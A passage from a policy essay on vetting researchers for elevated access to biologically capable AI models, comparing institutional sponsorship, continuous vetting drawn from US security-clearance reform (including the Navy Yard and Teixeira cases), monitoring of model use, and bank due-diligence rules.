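Sponsorship is meant to help people in this position. It works for researchers who already collaborate with a trusted university, but much less well for others. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to sponsor as a sign of risk, which seems unfair to someone whom no university knows well enough to vouch for. They reply that people with no institution and no cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. But they are discussing specialised tools, which they expressly contrast with general-purpose language models, so their argument gives less support to denying independent researchers elevated access to Claude or GPT.

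Automatic removal is also easier for rich institutions, because it needs a central login and up-to-date personnel records. An institute that keeps its staff list in a spreadsheet can't offer it. To include such an institute, an AI company would probably have to send someone there a short form every few months asking who still works in the laboratory.

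## The case for continuous evaluation, and the US clearance reform behind it

An AI company could use a short form to check who still works in a laboratory, but it would not learn whether any of them had since been convicted of a crime, gone into debt or fallen out with a supervisor. Supporters of continuous evaluation want the company to detect such changes by reassessing each person's trustworthiness for as long as they have access.

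Supporters of continuous evaluation argue that a check describes a person only on the day it takes place. Anyone who relies on it later assumes that the person hasn't changed in a way that matters, which is safe after a week but much less so after five years. An employer may notice a change, but like the hypothetical university with 300 approved researchers, it may have reasons not to report it.

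The case for continuous evaluation holds even if few people become less trustworthy after approval. If a company approved 10,000 scientists and only ten later became less trustworthy, it would still want to know about those ten. No initial check could have identified them, because there was no sign of the change yet.

It is harder to say whether anyone can detect these changes at a reasonable cost. The US government has been trying to detect them for about twenty years in people with security clearances, which allow access to classified information. It used to reinvestigate these people on a fixed schedule, but has now replaced almost all of those investigations with continuous vetting, a programme of automated record checks.

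### Periodic reinvestigation

Under the older practice of periodic reinvestigation, the government repeated a clearance holder's background investigation after a set number of years. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) gives the intervals as five years for Top Secret, ten for Secret and fifteen for Confidential, the lowest level.

Applicants filled in a long questionnaire about their past, and investigators checked the answers. An adjudicator then used 13 national guidelines to weigh any concerns against any mitigating factors and decided whether to grant the clearance. A reinvestigation updated the earlier investigation.

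People with Secret clearances got a much less thorough check than people with Top Secret clearances, and then went twice as long before the next one. In fiscal 2014, a Top Secret investigation cost $3,959, while a Secret investigation of a service member or contractor cost $210. The Secret investigation covered national and local records and a credit report, but the standards didn't require investigators to confirm jobs, education or references.

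The government also struggled to keep to its schedule. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's post on a job site for people with clearances, cites official 2017 training material that put the Top Secret interval at six years because of a backlog.

Between investigations, the government relied on people to report problems. The Department of Defense received about 45,000 reports a year on cleared people, mostly from the holders themselves, or roughly one for every hundred of the 4.6 million or so people it had eligible for access. Supervisors also had to report problems, but House of Representatives staff found that there was no effective way to enforce this before the next reinvestigation, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014).

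### Aaron Alexis and the Washington Navy Yard

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor with a Secret clearance, used a valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard. He shot and killed 12 people and wounded four before police killed him. The Department of Defense review and the U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) show what the government knew about him and when.

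| Date | What happened | Did anyone report it to the clearance office? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2007 | Investigators close his background investigation | Yes, they sent their findings |
| 11 March 2008 | The Navy's clearance office finds him eligible for Secret | The office made this decision itself |
| 10 August 2008 | Police in Georgia arrest him for disorderly conduct; a court later dismisses the charge | No |
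| 12 July 2009 | His commander punishes him for drunken disorder, and a later commander sets the punishment aside | No |
| 4 September 2010 | Police in Texas arrest him for firing a gun; prosecutors drop the charge | No |
| 31 January 2011 | He leaves active duty with an honourable discharge | Not an adverse event |
| September 2012 | A contractor hires him for work that needs a clearance | Not an adverse event |
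| August 2013 | He behaves erratically on work trips, and his employer briefly withdraws his access | No |
| 16 September 2013 | He attacks the Navy Yard | |
| August 2017 | His next reinvestigation would have been due | |

House staff write that he was cleared in 2007 and that his renewal was due in 2017. The Navy's records date the clearance decision to March 2008, but the 2017 renewal date is right because a Secret investigation was valid for ten years from the day it closed. The government's next review of him would have come almost four years after the shooting.

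His Navy squadron knew about both arrests but didn't report them to the clearance office. When reviewers asked why nobody had recorded them, a Navy official replied, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt." The squadron also saw no need to report them because his daily work didn't involve classified material.

The contractor that hired him in 2012 therefore saw a clean record, and its own background check raised no concerns. It could use his existing clearance without a new investigation because he had been out of service for less than two years. By then four and a half years had passed since anyone had assessed whether he should hold a clearance.

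In the weeks before the attack, Alexis complained that people were following him, that he heard voices and that microwaves were attacking him. His employer withdrew his access, sent him home to rest and restored his access on 9 August. It decided it didn't have to tell the government, since he had committed no crime and nobody had referred him for psychiatric evaluation. The Navy concluded that the employer's contract did require a report.

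The House Oversight Committee often uses this kind of case as evidence for continuous checks, and it shows how long someone could keep a clearance after the facts behind it had changed. But the first check was also poor. Seattle police had arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's car. He told the background investigator that he had "deflated" them, and the investigator never obtained the police report, which described the gun. A better investigation in 2007 might have kept him from getting a clearance at all.

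A shorter interval might also have helped. If Secret holders had been on the five-year schedule, his reinvestigation would have come due in August 2012, after both later arrests and just before the contractor hired him. The government had decided in December 2012 to move everyone to five years, but the Department of Defense hadn't yet made the change.

Automated checks could have found the arrests of 2008 and 2010 much sooner. An adjudicator might still have let him keep his clearance, since courts or prosecutors had dropped both charges and the Navy had already cleared him despite the 2004 arrest. The voices and the microwaves would probably not have appeared in any database the government was checking, and only the people around him could have reported them.

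The official reviews differ on how much difference a report would have made. The U.S. Navy concluded that he would have lost his access if his employer had reported his behaviour and officials had acted on the report properly. The Department of Defense said it was unknown whether a report in August would have led anyone to intervene in time, and warned that the clearance system was never designed to prevent this kind of violence.

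For elevated AI access, the Alexis case most weakens the view that a company can leave supervision to the institution. The squadron and the contractor both knew things about Alexis that the clearance office did not, and neither reported them. Neither seems to have meant any harm, as the squadron was being lenient and the contractor misunderstood the rules.

The Department of Defense also compared Alexis with two other insiders. Nidal Hasan, an Army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and Chelsea Manning, an Army specialist, gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. All three held clearances and had shown discontent or behaved strangely beforehand. This makes later checks look promising, but the reviewers chose the cases because they ended badly, and many other clearance holders complain about their employers and do nothing worse.

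### From early pilots to the end of reinvestigation

The government had been working on automated checks well before the shooting. In 2005 a Defense Department research centre developed the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES), which could search more than 40 government and commercial databases and apply rules to flag possible security risks. A 2008 executive order then made everyone with access to classified information subject to continuous evaluation, but in practice few people were evaluated this way. ACES could check at most 100,000 people a year, and only on request.

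The Army tried ACES on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and found unreported adverse information on 731 of them, or 21.7%. That led to 176 reinvestigations, 99 of which found serious problems such as drug abuse, domestic abuse or financial trouble. The Army revoked 55 clearances and suspended the access of the other 44 people.

About 3% of the people tested therefore lost their access, at least temporarily, over things the Army hadn't known. That is a lot for people the government had already judged trustworthy. But the published figures don't separate problems that arose after the clearance from older ones that the first investigation had missed. The new problems support repeated checking, but a more thorough first check might have caught the older ones.

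After the Navy Yard shooting, the Department of Defense recommended continuous evaluation for its entire cleared population. It also proposed a centre to combine reports from security, personnel, police and mental health staff. No single event in the gunman's history had looked especially alarming, but the reviewers thought the pattern would have prompted an investigation if anyone had seen the events together.

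The government planned to extend the record checks to 100,000 more people by October 2014, according to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014). A federal plan from the same period, the *Cross Agency Priority Goal* for clearance reform, listed continuous evaluation alongside better investigations and information sharing.

The larger reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018 in response to a more basic problem, a backlog of background investigations. This account comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform.

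A 1995 executive order still requires periodic reinvestigation. But according to Jones, officials decided in February 2020 that enrolling someone in a continuous vetting programme of a sufficient standard would satisfy the requirement. In January 2021 they set out a phased move away from reinvestigations across the executive branch.

By October 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all of its service members, civilians and contractors with clearances, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). Congress's audit office, GAO (2025), later reported the council's statement that agencies had enrolled all national security personnel, but considered the wider reforms only partly implemented.

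Reinvestigations took longer to disappear. On 19 May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the government's background investigations, announced that cleared contractors would no longer need reinvestigations. At the end of June it also stopped offering them to other agencies, with a few exceptions.

Jones reports that agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March 2025) and 100 in the same quarter a year later. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) confirms both figures and adds that the number fell again, to 73, between April and June 2026.

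This drop was less dramatic than it looks because the old system had already mostly ended. Checking 3.6 million people once every ten years would take about 90,000 reinvestigations a quarter, far more than the 7,716 requested before the drop. The Performance Accountability Council attributes those requests to agencies that kept ordering reinvestigations they no longer needed. The figures also count new requests, not completed reinvestigations. Jones estimates from an official chart that the government still completed about 5,200 national security reinvestigations in the last three months of 2025, from earlier requests.

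The reform now extends to people without clearances whose jobs depend on public trust. Agencies had enrolled 54% of this group by mid-2026, and 78% of everyone they vet. The council wants the whole federal workforce enrolled by September 2028.

### How continuous vetting works

"Continuous" here means that computers repeatedly check the people enrolled in the programme against various databases, not that anyone watches them all day. An official looks at a case only if something turns up. The official definition, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), also includes information held by the person's own agency and investigative steps triggered by a date or an event.

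The process begins with enrolment and consent. Under the 2026 guidance, cleared contractors fill in a personal history questionnaire every five years and sign releases that allow the government to obtain records about them. They must also enrol in Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps their fingerprints on file and reports new entries in their criminal records, so they don't have to be fingerprinted again for each check. The DCSA, the agency that runs the contractor programme, describes Rap Back as a continuous review of a person's records while they remain eligible.

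The system then searches government and commercial databases. In 2021 it looked for criminal activity and links to terrorism. Officials planned to add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel at the next stage, called 1.5, and were still discussing whether to add social media. People in national security posts are now at stage 1.5, and the council expects to move them to the final stage in fiscal 2028.

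These searches can find only what somebody has entered in a database. The Department of Defense warned in 2013 that FBI and state databases lacked many criminal records that local police held. The House Oversight Committee found that 450 police departments, including those of New York and Seattle, didn't cooperate fully with federal background investigators. Even with frequent searches, an arrest in one of these cities could go unnoticed for some time.

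When a search finds a record that might matter, the system produces an alert so that a person will review it. Staff then validate the alert, which presumably includes checking that the record belongs to the right person, since names and birth dates can match by accident. They also note whether the clearance holder or someone else had already reported the matter.

Vergun describes one alert that worked well. On 31 July the system found an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault, over an incident the day before. The person's next scheduled reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Staff validated the alert and told the police and the security manager at the person's workplace. Police caught the suspect, and the government removed the person's access.

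Few alerts are likely to be so clear. If the facts are in doubt, investigators look further, for instance by interviewing the person or getting the full police report. The government now uses its remaining national security reinvestigations mainly for serious problems of this kind. Full investigations used to be scheduled by date, but now an alert usually triggers them. This makes the work harder to plan, and the number of alerts waiting for investigation grew from about 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

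An adjudicator then decides how the facts affect the person's clearance. The guidelines allow for mitigating factors, so a debt that someone is paying off may count for much less than one they hid. The adjudicator can close the matter or let the person keep the clearance on conditions. The Navy set conditions in 2008, when it told Alexis to get financial counselling and settle his debts, but the clearance office had no way to check whether he did.

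In more serious cases the government can suspend access while it investigates, or revoke the clearance. Suspension is useful because it doesn't require certainty. An AI company could similarly suspend a researcher's elevated access for a few days, although a false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

### What clearance holders must report themselves

Even with automated checks, clearance holders must still tell their security officer about certain events and relationships, such as some contacts with foreigners. Jones stresses that this duty applies even if the government would probably find out anyway. In 2013, the Department of Defense described reports of bankruptcies, arrests for drunk driving, mental health problems and breaches of security rules.

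Heather Green, who oversaw vetting operations at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, told Vergun that she wanted people with money troubles to report them before the system produced an alert. She said that someone who did so would most likely get some kind of help before the trouble grew into a security risk.

Automated checks and self-reporting can support each other. The Department of Defense expected more people to report their own problems once they knew that a computer might find them. Self-reports also help the adjudicator, because an arrest is weaker evidence against someone who disclosed it the next morning than against someone who hid it for a year. The incentive to report is probably weaker for matters that leave no record, such as hearing voices or resenting a supervisor.

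People will also report less if they expect a report to lead to punishment. The Department of Defense found that supervisors and colleagues were unwilling to "ruin a career" over something that might be minor, and thought many saw a report on someone's mental health as a penalty. It recommended a reporting system that people wouldn't see as punitive.

The five-year questionnaire gives contractors a regular occasion to disclose things they haven't reported. It also preserves a scheduled check, though a much lighter one than a reinvestigation. An AI company could similarly check employment automatically throughout the year and use a short form at longer intervals to ask about changes that no database would show.

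Record checks and honest forms don't show what people do with their access. A clearance holder with no debts, no arrests and a truthful questionnaire could be copying secret files. A separate US presidential policy, issued in November 2012 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, required agencies to monitor how their employees use classified networks.

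## The case for monitoring use rather than the person

AI companies can monitor how people use their models, just as US agencies monitor their classified networks. Supporters of the third position want companies to put most of their effort into this monitoring, which means analysing an account's prompts and the model's responses over time.

An AI company is badly placed to investigate people, because it can't normally see a researcher's debts or arrests. But software can examine every request to a model the company hosts, because those requests pass through computers that it or a cloud partner runs. Requests are also more directly related to misuse. Debt is weak evidence, since most people in debt never misuse anything. A request for help making a virus spread more easily may be innocent too, but it bears directly on the harm the company wants to prevent.

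Monitoring use also works when nobody reports a change. A university may keep quiet about a researcher who misuses a model, but the researcher's requests still reach the provider. Requests from a criminal using a stolen account or API key reach the provider too.

### Why Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days

A company can check each request as it arrives and then delete it if a single request is enough to show the danger, but some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion (in which criminals steal data and demand payment). Anthropic's classifiers have to analyse many requests together to find such campaigns, so the company has to store the requests for a while.

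Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a Covered Model as one whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. There are six so far, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also covers customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

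The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs. They now have to turn retention on in any workspace that uses a Covered Model, but can leave it off elsewhere. Anthropic is offering some customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models, and plans to let some hold the stored data themselves.

Automated systems search the stored conversations for harmful content. Anthropic says none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic staff will therefore probably never read most researchers' prompts.

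Deleting the data limits what Anthropic can investigate later. Suppose the postdoc's university discovers in September that a colleague borrowed the account in June. Anthropic would probably have deleted the June conversations by then, unless something had led it to keep them.

### Comparing requests with the approved purpose

Feldman and colleagues add two kinds of monitoring to the institutional vouching in their first tier. The second tier screens the output of a biological design tool, usually a sequence of letters that describes a piece of DNA or a protein. The host's software compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of a hazardous function. If a sequence looks dangerous and the user's stated purpose doesn't justify it, the host can hold it back until a person reviews it.

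They illustrate this with two researchers. One is developing influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer confirms that they fit the vaccine work, and the researcher carries on. The other applied to work on mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes in the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If this researcher generates similar viral sequences, the host starts a more serious review. The two sets of sequences could be nearly identical, but the host treats them differently because the researchers gave different purposes when they applied. The second researcher may still be innocent, perhaps because the laboratory has started a new project without telling the host.

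The third tier covers behaviour over a longer period. The host adds up signals such as repeated flagged outputs, unexpected patterns of access, and work that doesn't match the researcher's stated goals. Once the total passes a threshold, a person reviews the account. Software can delay a single result on its own, but Feldman and colleagues insist on human review before the host suspends or revokes anyone's access.

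A general-purpose language model mostly answers in prose, which a company can't check against a database of pathogen sequences, but the company can compare a customer's questions with the approved purpose. OpenAI does this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, looking for use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose" and considering both how risky the activity is and what it seems to be for. It also investigates signs of cyber misuse that don't fit a customer's life sciences work. A genomics laboratory that began asking how to break into computers would be easy to identify, but if it began asking about viruses, a reviewer would have to find out whether it had a legitimate reason, such as a new grant.

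Hosts can also monitor some behaviour without reading any content. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* gives the examples of a sudden surge in downloads, access from an unexpected country, and suspicious downloads in the week before a user leaves their job. To spot the last of these, the host would need to know the leaving date, usually from the employer. The paper also describes software that learns how a person types and moves the cursor. This might have caught the colleague who borrowed the postdoc's account in June, but the software needs months of tracking before it can recognise a user well enough.

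According to the paper, hosts don't yet have good baselines for normal activity and will get false alarms until they do. This is a serious problem in research, where normal activity changes a lot. A scientist may ask few questions for months and then hundreds in the week before a grant deadline.

Screening the content is imperfect too. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that plan changes to the human genome. In a test using safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences, the best classifier caught 72% of the stand-ins (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences. General language models were unreliable at judging sequences. A screen like this would miss a good deal, and even a 1% false-positive rate could produce many false alerts if nearly all users are honest. But a host that also follows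 behaviour over time has more than one chance to notice a problem.

### What banks do

The banking rules that Feldman and colleagues borrow require a bank to monitor its customers' transactions after the first identity check. Banks also have to decide when to check a customer again, so their rules are directly relevant to whether an AI company needs fixed renewal dates.

The US rules come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that works against money laundering. According to its FAQs on customer due diligence (*CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs*, 2026), a bank must understand what each customer relationship is for. The bank uses this understanding to form a baseline, such as how many deposits the customer usually makes in a month or whether to expect wire transfers. If activity departs from the baseline, the bank considers whether the activity is suspicious and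 whether the information on file is out of date. The reviewer in the mitochondrial example makes much the same comparison.

Under FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), US banks have an "event-driven" duty to update customer information, rather than a duty to refresh it on fixed dates. One possible trigger is a customer who starts sending money abroad for no apparent reason. The 2026 guidance keeps this position. Banks may review customers regularly if they think the risk justifies it, but a routine review doesn't by itself oblige them to collect anything again.

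Criminals can hide behind companies, so companies face the most detailed rules. A bank has to identify a company's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who runs it.

| What happens | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A company opens its first account | Identify the owners and verify their identities |
| The same company opens another account | Nothing new about the owners, unless the bank has reason to doubt its information or its own risk procedures call for a check |
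| A routine review raises no concerns | Nothing, though the bank may update its records if it wants to |
| Monitoring reveals an unexplained change in activity | Consider whether to report it and whether the customer information needs updating |
| Monitoring reveals that an owner has moved house | Update the address |
| Monitoring reveals a new owner | Identify the new owner and verify their identity |

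The change in the second row is recent. Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's owners, or at least get the company to confirm that the details on file were still right, almost every time it opened a new account, however soon after the last one. Bank associations complained that this was a lot of work for no benefit. In February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) dropped the requirement but kept the duty to monitor transactions.

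Opponents of yearly re-checks of scientists could reasonably cite this order. FinCEN, which has long experience with the problem, decided that banks could rely on a first check, monitoring, and further checks when something changes. But it conceded that repeated checks might produce useful information, and it based its decision partly on the Trump administration's policy of cutting the cost of regulation. It gave no figures for how many false or outdated records the repeated checks had found, so the order doesn't show how much banks miss by checking less often.

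Monitoring is also easier for banks than for AI companies. Money laundering consists of transactions, so a bank can see part of the crime, and each transaction has an amount and a recipient that software can compare with earlier ones. An AI company sees questions and answers, while the harm it fears would happen later in a laboratory. Changes in the subject of someone's questions are harder to measure than changes in the size of their deposits.

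### Whether monitoring can replace vetting

Vetting and monitoring can partly substitute for each other. GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, and OpenAI monitors the more closely vetted one less strictly. Carter and Butchello's framework combines a lighter initial check with monitoring of online use.

Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse, but that monitoring can't establish who was responsible unless identities have been verified. A company that finds misuse on an anonymous account can close the account, but it doesn't know whom to keep out in future or which university to contact.

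Monitoring also depends on what the company learned at the start. If the company had no record of what the vaccine researcher and the mitochondrial researcher were working on, it would have the same evidence about both. It would have to let both continue, stop both, or ask them about their work, which would be late vetting.

The initial record doesn't have to stay accurate, because monitoring can show when it needs updating. If a laboratory's questions move from plant genetics to respiratory viruses, the company could ask why and record the new purpose within days, whereas a yearly check might not reach the laboratory for months. Monitoring is arguably better than a scheduled check at catching changes of purpose, provided the change shows up in the questions.

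Monitoring use is much less effective at detecting changes of affiliation. A postdoc who leaves a laboratory may keep asking about the same viruses from the same laptop, so the software would have nothing unusual to flag. Linking access to the university's personnel records would reveal the departure much more reliably.

An alert also gives the company and the institution a reason to combine what they know. If the company asked why a postdoc's questions had drifted from the project, the supervisor might mention that the postdoc was angry, and the anger and the change in questions together would be more worrying than either alone. The supervisor might instead explain that the project had changed, and the company could close the matter without interrupting anyone's work.

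### What monitoring misses

The mitochondrial researcher is an easy case because the stated work had nothing to do with viruses, but a vaccine researcher who meant harm would have an innocent explanation for nearly everything the software flagged. Elevated access is meant for people whose ordinary work looks dangerous, so comparing requests with the stated purpose works worst for the people whose access has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic faced this difficulty with the scientists it banned in 2026. Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse by someone with a genuine affiliation is hard to detect, and that no system of access control fully solves the problem.

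Monitoring can also come too late. If a reviewer reads a flagged conversation three days later, the company can suspend the account but can't take back the answer. Blocking in real time avoids the delay, but it also stops some legitimate work by mistake.

The AI company also cannot see what a researcher does with an answer after the session ends, so others have to monitor the later steps. A 2024 US framework calls on companies that make custom DNA to screen the sequences and verify their customers. Feldman and colleagues want controls at both the design and manufacturing stages, since controls at either stage can catch something the other misses.

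Use monitoring doesn't work for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer never receives the requests. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't govern these models. They suggest that the US government use research funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological design models on hosted services. This might slow the spread of future models, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

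*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes keeping hazardous data in secure computing environments without letting researchers download it. They would send their code to the data, and only results that pass a risk check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way for health research. The operators can monitor everything done with the data because no one takes a copy away. However, training large AI models in such an environment may require special computing clusters.

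## Whether continuous vetting works, and whether it transfers to researchers

A company that hosts its own models can monitor every request, but it still has to decide whether to also check the people making the requests. The best evidence on continuous vetting comes from the US clearance system, which tested automated record checks on tens of thousands of people before adopting them. The checks clearly find debts, arrests and other adverse records that nobody had reported, but it is much less clear that this has prevented leaks or attacks.

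### What the pilots found

ClearanceJobs reported that a 2014 federal review of the clearance process cited the Army's pilot of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) as a success, and that about 3% of the people tested in the pilot lost their access. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) describes the design. The Army drew a random sample of 4,000 cleared personnel but checked only 3,370 of them, perhaps because some had left or no longer held clearances. It ran their details through ACES, searched social media, and used a commercial provider's records of bankruptcies, court judgments and jail bookings. Because the sample was random, the results should roughly represent the Army's cleared population, including people nobody suspected of anything.

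Herbig and colleagues count 35 revocations by May 2013, plus 18 people who kept their access on conditions. Six months later, the Department of Defense counted 55 revocations and 44 suspensions, presumably because the Army had decided more cases by then. A suspension isn't a final decision, so the number who permanently lost their clearances could be from 55 to 99.

Earlier tests of the same system flagged far fewer people.

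| Test | People checked | Share flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3% | More than half of the adjudicators surveyed said the system flagged too many minor issues |
| Seven Defense Department offices, 2004–05 | 12,710 | 3% | Adjudicators took some action in 23.4% of flagged cases |
| Army, 2012–13 | 3,370 | 21.7% | The Army revoked 55 clearances and suspended the access of 44 people |

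The rates differ so much partly because the designers decide what to flag. After the Air Force adjudicators complained, the designers changed the financial thresholds, which cut the share flagged to roughly 5%. The share of people who faced any consequence is more informative. It was about 3% in the Army pilot and about 0.7% in the 2004–05 test, where the "action" could have been milder than losing a clearance.

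Automated checks also did well against traditional investigations when combined with other methods. In a 2012 test on 2,494 contractors, ACES together with the applicant's questionnaire, an interview and local police checks found issues at almost the same rate as a full investigation (78% against 78.7%), though each method missed cases that the other found. In an earlier test at the Department of Homeland Security, ACES found nothing in 30 cases with known issues, and investigators had discovered 16 of those issues only by interviewing the person. None of the 30 people lost or were denied a clearance because of these issues. A company that bought record checks without the interviews would find fewer issues than the 2012 results suggest.

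Apart from the Defense Department's totals for the Army pilot, these figures come from Herbig and colleagues, who worked at or for the research centre that built ACES and had an interest in its success. More importantly, the tests counted records found and decisions made, not harm prevented. For example, the Army pilot found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debt, but didn't show that any of them would have sold secrets. To show that the checks prevent harm, researchers would have to show that flagged people were more likely to misuse their access. The Army pilot couldn't have shown this, because misuse is so rare that a sample of 3,370 people might not include any leakers.

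### How much sooner problems come to light

The Department of Defense has reported that potentially adverse information now surfaces about three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, an article on a job site for people with clearances. If the figures are right, the improvement is large, but much of it comes from the old schedule being so slow. Almost any frequent check would beat one every five or ten years. An AI company that already re-verified its users every year could find such information at most a year sooner by switching to continuous checks.

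Figures like these may also exaggerate the gain, since someone might have reported the problem before the next reinvestigation anyway. In Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), William Lietzau, then the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compared continuous vetting with waiting for the next reinvestigation in the case of the person wanted for attempted murder. But the police already had a warrant, and an employer would probably have noticed an arrest for attempted murder within days.

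Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports another of Lietzau's examples, a terrorism alert in January 2021 about someone who had joined the programme three days earlier. Because the alert came so soon, the information behind it may well have predated enrolment, so a better initial check might have caught it, as it might have caught some of the problems in the Army pilot.

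### What the government measures

Finding a problem sooner prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and the US government has little reliable information about how quickly agencies do so. In 2017 GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended developing measures of how well continuous evaluation was performing. Four years later, GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance process, still hadn't assessed this, according to HSToday. About a year later, Congress passed a law requiring the office to develop measures, Raw Story reported.

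GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies were supposed to supply for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or missing. Six of the seven agencies gave no figure for a statistic that bears directly on preventing harm, the average time an agency takes to remove someone's access after it validates an alert that suggests an imminent threat. The DCSA, which runs continuous vetting for the Department of Defense and other agencies, said its computer systems don't record this time. Officials at the intelligence office told GAO that, of the data they collect, they use only the data on timeliness to assess progress towards their goals.

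The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the wider reform, rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" in mid-2026, mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Its main indicators for this goal are the percentages of people enrolled, which measure how many people the government checks but not whether the checks prevent leaks.

Agencies are more positive about continuous vetting. When GAO surveyed them, they named real-time information about their staff as the main benefit of the reform. They are well placed to know whether the alerts are useful, but they didn't have to show that the alerts made anyone safer.

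Continuous vetting may work despite the lack of evidence. It may deter people from misusing their access and remove some who would have gone on to leak, but neither effect leaves a record. One way to learn more would be to check what the databases contained before known insider cases. The government could also have compared agencies that enrolled their staff early with those that enrolled them late, although it would have needed far better data than GAO found.

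### The Jack Teixeira case

Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to a group on Discord, an online chat platform. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he received his Top Secret clearance on 29 June 2021, and the FBI thinks he began posting secrets as early as February 2022, less than eight months later.

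The government was almost certainly vetting him continuously throughout, since the DCSA had enrolled every service member with a clearance by October 2021. This is an inference, because the Inspector General's summary doesn't mention his enrolment, but there is no obvious reason the agency would have left him out. The older system wouldn't have caught him either, since his next reinvestigation would have been due in about 2026.

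His colleagues repeatedly noticed warning signs. In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence on Top Secret websites, which he didn't need for his job maintaining the computers. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down. On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. His unit told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. In October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some himself, apparently using secret material. His superiors ordered him to stop. On 30 January 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

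The unit wrote memos about the last three incidents but did not share them. After the fourth, it gave security officials a heavily toned-down account without the memos, and the officials took no further action. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that three people understood their duty to report and deliberately failed to do so. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News.

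The Inspector General thought a proper report would probably have shortened the leaks by several months. It couldn't have prevented them, since the first incident came about five months after the leaker started posting.

Automated record checks were unlikely to detect any of this, because nothing his colleagues saw would have appeared in a police or credit database. The government didn't know about his life online either. GBH's *The Discord Leaks documentary explores red flags Jack Teixeira's superiors ignored* (2023) explains that investigators ask applicants about their travel, finances and contacts but don't require them to disclose which Discord servers they use. Carrie Wibben, a former deputy director of the DCSA, told KRDO that background checks include a high-level review of social media posts, but privacy safeguards rule out more invasive searches.

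Teixeira's initial background investigation found negative information, which adjudicators weighed before clearing him. They didn't pass it on to his unit, and the Inspector General thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by approving a researcher despite some doubts and never telling the researcher's university, which would then have no reason to take a small incident seriously.

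Monitoring his use of the network would probably have been the best way to catch him. His job was to maintain the system, but he was reading its contents, and software could have flagged that mismatch between role and use, much as Feldman and colleagues propose for biological design tools. But the unit couldn't monitor what people printed, and he sometimes worked unsupervised for hours at night. His reading might have been hard to flag even with good software, because the unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, which made an interest in intelligence look normal.

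The Teixeira case shows that someone can pass every automated check while misusing access for over a year. Like the Navy Yard shooting, it also weakens the argument for relying on the institution. But a single failure can't show that record checks are useless, and the well-known cases are nearly all failures because people whose access the government removes in time don't become famous.

### The Select Agent Program

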